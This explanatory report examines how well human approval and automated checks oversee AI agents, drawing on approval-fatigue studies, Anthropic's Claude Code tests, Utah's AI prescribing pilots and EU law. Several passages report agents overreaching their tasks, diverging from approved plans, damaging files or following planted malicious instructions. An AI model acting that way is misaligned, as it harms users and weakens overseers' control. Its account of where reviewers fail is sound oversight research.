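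| Approving each step | Answers 400 requests | Attention fades |
| Reviewing afterwards | Compares all 400 files with the originals | Too late if the assistant has deleted the originals |
| Sampling | Compares 40 files | Nobody looks at the other 360 |

Approving a plan is often enough for consent, and it is the best time for a person to mention something the assistant does not know. It protects less well against errors. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, but the agent may not follow it. A firm can make the plan more reliable by having software enforce it, for instance by letting the assistant copy files but not delete them.

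Checking a sample of the assistant's work gives any one client little protection, but it lets the firm measure how often the assistant errs, which the firm needs to know before it removes other checks. As agents take on longer tasks, people cannot approve every action, but Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

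On 5 October 2026, Utah began an experiment in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne without a doctor's appointment. Practising medicine normally requires a state licence, so the company is operating for one year under a special state programme, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

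The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to reveal much about rare harm. If 3% of patients suffered a serious reaction, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100 (0.97^100). This matters less for acne creams than it would for heart drugs. The agreement figure will also be more informative if the doctors choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, because people tend to agree with a suggestion they have read.

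In the last stage, nobody checks most prescriptions. If the AI made ten wrong ones in a month, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Patients also have weekly check-ins, and those who are not improving go to a clinician, which should reveal some errors that the sample misses.

Only the doctors' check loosens. Every patient still has to give informed consent, however accurate the AI becomes.

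An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, has proved contentious. Doctors check the AI's output as it happens for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the programme in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That reply holds only for the first phase. The state involved board members in designing the acne pilot.

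### What law and guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that people tend to over-trust it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both requirements start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as do the Act's logging duties.

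Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

Data protection law covers decisions that are more routine. A firm that wants to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR has to show that a person took part in the decision. Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 require this involvement to be meaningful, which means the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's 2025 Act makes "meaningful human involvement" a statutory test.

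The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but it is written for AI agents and covers ordinary office work that the EU's high-risk rules leave out. A firm designing an approval step needs both, because Singapore's framework is more specific about when an agent should stop and ask, while the EU rules concentrate on what the person overseeing it must be able to do.

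### The moral crumple zone

A person who is asked to approve an automated system's action is easy to blame if it goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

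One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and it returned control to them when the speed readings had become unreliable.

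Having limited control over an automated system does not always excuse the person supervising it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had stopped putting a second employee in the car. They also found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. It seems fair to blame both Uber and Vasquez, who had less control than an ordinary driver but could have watched the road.

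In delegated work, an approver's control often depends on settings someone else chose. Farrag and Saber think the documentation for coding agents is consistent with Elish's concern, because an agent can appear as the author of a change while the vendor's terms leave the customer responsible. But the customer is usually a company, so an employee takes the blame only if the company passes it on to them.

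### Green's critique and the replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally cannot do the oversight expected of them. It also argues that requiring this oversight makes things worse, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

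Green wanted an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. He did not conclude that agencies should simply remove the human.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, partly answers this by pointing out that people are kept in the loop for many purposes besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons, respecting the dignity of those affected or slowing a process down. Green's evidence is strongest against the claim that people catch errors. An approver who rarely spots a mistake can still give consent or supply a missing fact. But a firm cannot use this reply to defend telling its customers that a person checks everything.

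Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of Green's diagnosis but think better design could help. They suggest deliberate pauses, displays that help people catch up on what an agent is doing, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating overseers. Green's demand for evidence applies to these measures too. A shop has no equivalent of public review, but before relying on its approvers, it could still test whether they catch errors.

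### What mock jurors thought of radiologists

Experiments on medical AI give some idea of how people assign blame when a professional disagrees with software. Bernstein and colleagues published one in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem.

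| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist got little or no protection from software that agreed, but suffered considerable damage from overruling software that turned out to be right. Michael Bernstein, quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), said that missing something AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Participants who were also told how often the AI was wrong were less harsh on radiologists who had disagreed with it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

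*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the team's next experiment, which tested whether the order of work matters to 282 participants. In the case they judged, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a radiologist overlooked a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. About 75% of participants sided with the patient in the first version and 53% in the second, although the radiologist made the same mistake in both.

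*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants blamed doctors less for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead did not similarly reduce blame.

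These participants read short summaries, not the full testimony of expert witnesses at a trial. In many countries, court-appointed experts have more influence over such cases than lay jurors do. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore extended the research across legal systems.

If real juries react the same way, professionals will have an incentive to defer to the AI. A radiologist who expects more blame for overruling a correct warning can avoid that blame by accepting every warning. The hospital would then pay for a human check and get very little independent judgement from it.

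### When it is fair to blame the approver

An approver deserves blame only if they had a real chance to stop the error. In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed that an effective overseer needs power over the system, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and intentions that fit the role. In an office, an approver mostly needs time, information and the power to refuse.

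A person who authorises actions needs enough time to check them. A manager who spends an eight-hour day on 300 requests has 96 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the manager can check only 120 of them. It would be unfair to blame the manager for missing an error among the other 180, unless they had chosen that workload or hidden the problem.

Approvers need to know the exact action and its likely effect, and they need some evidence they can check independently. They also need to know how often the assistant makes errors and what those errors look like. They must have enough skill to use this information, so a new clerk should not be the only check on a tax calculation.

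The person approving an action must have real power to refuse it. A refusal must stop the action, and the approver must be able to ask a question or refer the case to somebody else. An employer takes away most of that power if it counts refusals against its staff or sets a target they can meet only by accepting nearly everything. Before blaming an employee, the employer should have to show that these conditions were met, because it controls them.

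Steven Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT's invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, could have looked the cases up, had time to do so, and was free to leave them out. Brandt approved the assistant's request within 86 seconds, which was enough time to compare two numbers, but his screen showed neither.

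## How well human approval catches errors

L. Brandt might have approved the £120 refund even if his screen had shown the amount. In experiments, people who had to approve an AI agent's actions let through between a quarter and 86% of the bad ones.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job leaves a person to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and takes away the practice they would need to step in. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students doing a simulated flight task without a computer aid noticed 97% of certain events. Students with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to mention them. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on a machine instead of looking for oneself "automation bias".

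Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests, also predates AI assistants. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported in 2013 that Chrome users clicked through 70% of the browser's warnings about insecure connections, but no more than a quarter of its warnings about malicious sites. So people do heed some warnings, and their response depends a lot on what a warning tells them and how often similar warnings have been false alarms.

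### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's August 2026 company post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports the largest test of human approval of AI agents' actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study using Claude Code, which asks for permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

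Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated check, a separate model that allows or blocks each command, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. The decline among testers looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous commands at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests may just have been those who clicked through them fastest.

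Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so even a very careful reader might approve just as many. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. The two figures are not fully comparable, because a user may reject a safe plan simply to get something different.

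Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results. It was announcing that the automated check would replace most approval requests by default on several of its plans, and it says business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. In an interview the month before, Anthropic staff told Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI, that almost everyone at the company already used the check and that forthcoming tests would show it was much safer than the average human reviewer.

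The testers also risked little, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. The owner of a real database might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous. The 13.6% probably does not apply exactly to a firm's own staff, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which is a more serious omission.

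Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The groups were not randomly assigned, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, so the automated check may explain only part of the difference.

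### Errors in finished work

People might do better when they have time to inspect finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

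Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required test, but the extra check was often too general to help. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

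Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so a firm cannot assume that its heaviest users of AI are its best reviewers. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of the gain.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly attention fades.

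*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work as they normally would. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer.

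The second study tested three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

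The third study compared an improved version of the list with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. When participants correctly spotted an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the improved list and 271 with the ordinary record. They judged 77% of all answers correctly with the list and 73% with the record, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the list, at 4.8 out of 7, than with the record, at 3.6.

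### Why some studies found much higher rates

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven.

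Even that figure may understate how carefully they read. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts this as overreach because nobody had asked for the call, but a traveller could reasonably welcome it.

In the second experiment of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. They refused 45% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 76% with the most helpful display.

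| Study | How common errors were | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in two tasks out of six | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Two answers out of three | 39% to 65%, depending on the display |
| Yan | Seven actions out of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | One request out of two | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |

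The tasks differed in many ways, but people caught the smallest share of errors where errors were rarest. This fits older research on visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Serious errors by an office assistant should be rare too, so a firm should expect its approvers to perform more like Anthropic's testers than like Yan's.

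### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about AI agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what would happen. Some reports fell into both groups. Among the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved harm that nobody could fully reverse.

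Even a careful reader can miss an error if the approval request gives too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine to a programmer, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

These reports cannot show how often approval works, because people don't post complaints about dangerous commands they correctly refused. They do show that many users had stopped receiving approval requests altogether, which a laboratory test of approval would miss. Zhong and colleagues blame the number of requests, which can reach hundreds in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent.

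### When asking is worth the cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the loss it would cause, and c the cost of asking. Asking prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so as a way of catching errors it is worthwhile only if

p × d × L > c

Take two invented figures: one action in 1,000 is wrong (p = 0.001), and each approval request costs $0.50, or about 36 seconds of work at $50 an hour. If the reviewer catches 17% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, asking is worth the money only when the possible loss exceeds about $2,900 ($0.50 ÷ 0.00017). If the reviewer catches 5%, the break-even loss is $10,000. Even with a perfect reviewer it is $500, so on these figures it was not worth interrupting Brandt over a £60 lamp.

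The burden of asking for approval should include the harm from delays and from rejecting good actions. As in the Hand formula, the loss from an error includes harm to outsiders, and it is smaller if somebody can easily undo the action. The rule leaves out consent and other reasons for asking that are unrelated to catching errors.

Most firms do not know d, the share of errors their reviewers catch, but they can measure it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 8 out of 50, d is about 16%. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the results to judge individual staff.

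### Why asking about everything weakens every question

The break-even rule treats each request separately, but every extra request can lower the reviewer's chance of catching an error in the others. Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions a day. An error could cost $50,000 in each of ten actions and $100 in each of the other 90. The chance of error and the cost of asking are the same as before.

If the firm asks only about the ten expensive actions and the reviewer catches 17% of errors, it prevents an average loss of $85 a day and spends $5. If it asks about all 100 and the catch rate falls to 10%, it prevents $50.90 and spends $50. Asking about the other 90 actions prevents 90 cents of loss on them, but the lower catch rate adds $35 of loss on the expensive ten.

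*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gives full attention to a limited number of requests. Each request beyond that limit makes the reviewer two percentage points less reliable, until they catch only 20% of dangerous actions. Suppose the limit is 25 requests and one dangerous action comes after 50 routine ones. If the system asks for approval of about 88% of routine actions, the dangerous one is the reviewer's 45th request, and they have a 40% chance of approving it. If the system asks about only 26% of routine actions, the dangerous one is about the 14th request, and the reviewer catches it.

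Turan also applied the simulation to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. With a capacity of 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy asked about 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about every action was also worse than asking about only some of them with capacities of 10 and 50.

Turan accepts that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages are also a poor guide to an ordinary office, because two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's figures suggests that reviewers do tire. But in Yan's experiment, participants who received ten requests approved 46% of the overreaching actions, while those who received 18 approved 40%. Cutting the number of requests did not make people noticeably more careful in a session of about 11 minutes.

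### Which remedies work

Some systems reduce the number of approval requests by asking only about consequential actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before acting in the real world, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses the riskiest tasks. It is difficult to decide which actions should require approval. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one rated 45 safe.

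Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed it. In the other three, the changes remained for the user to review, and the experiment does not show whether a tired user would have rejected them.

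Letting users write their own rules worked badly in Yan's experiment. One group decided in advance whether the assistant should always, sometimes or never spend money, send messages, delete things or read private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Yan recruited some of the group later, so participants were not assigned entirely at random. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

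**Approving a plan.** The 39% rejection rate suggests that Claude Code's users take plans seriously, but it does not show how many bad plans they catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also notes that somebody approving a general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. For example, a manager who approved a plan to refund one broken lamp could not have seen the £120.

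**Clearer displays**

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of displaying an agent's requests for approval. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but the agent asks to send a file containing the full invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient, and an ordinary prompt doesn't show that the file contains more than the totals.

With a short description of the action, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full history reduced it to 32.5%. When the researchers arranged the same facts around the action's consequence, the rate was 24.2%, but only 20 people used each display, so this last improvement could be due to chance. With the consequence-based display, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description,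 and participants refused 14% of harmless requests instead of 8%.

Most of the gain came from giving people facts they had lacked. Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues already had the full record, which may be why arranging it better mainly made them more confident. Because a detailed display takes longer to read, it suits expensive actions better than routine ones.

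Automated checks have the best measured results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on real commands, in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions where an agent had gone too far. With so few cases of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Yan notes that outside testing has also found that automated permission systems miss some overreach when requests are deliberately ambiguous.

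Hossain and colleagues got a similar result with a different check, which tracks where the data in each file came from. In 120 test runs containing planted malicious instructions, it cut unauthorised effects from 52 to 6. With the check, the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, 100 out of 120 rather than 104.

An automated check is cheap enough that it can be worth running on almost every action. If it costs one cent per action and catches 83% of errors, then at the same invented error rate it breaks even when each error would cause a loss of about $12.

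Two reviewers who each catch 17% of errors would together catch 31% if their mistakes were independent (1 − 0.83²). In practice, they look at the same screen, tire in the same way and may rely on each other. In a 2001 study of automation bias, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person flight crews did no better than pilots working alone. Mitchell and colleagues propose a second human check for consequential actions, but none of these experiments on AI agents tested one.

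Anthropic's figures suggest that a person adds little to an automated check. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of them. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. With the invented error rate and cost used earlier, adding a human reviewer would save money only when the potential loss is above about $88,000. A reviewer who saw only a few important requests a day might do better than these testers, and might also have information that the software lacks.

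In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone outperformed the AI.

### Who answers when software does the approving

A deployer is usually responsible to its customers for its assistant's errors, whether an employee or an automated check approved the action. The type of approval affects the evidence of whether the deployer was careful.

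Anthropic's advice could matter in such a dispute. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it had earlier written that the check was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review". A firm that let the check alone approve the deletion of its live database would struggle to explain why it had ignored that advice. But a firm that relied on a tired employee might also have to explain why it did not use a cheap check that catches far more errors. Under the Hand formula, a careful firm may need to run the check on every action and also have a well-informed person review the few that could cause very large losses.

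Vendors also take on some risk when they turn these checks on by default. A customer who never chose the setting can argue that the vendor did, and a published catch rate of 89% encourages customers to rely on the checks.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a second model's review of a decision about a person does not count as human involvement. If a lender replaces its loan officer's review with an automated check, its loan decisions are solely automated, however accurate the check is.

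When an automated check approves an action, the firm should log which version of the check was used and who chose to rely on the check, so that the blame does not fall on whoever happened to be logged in.
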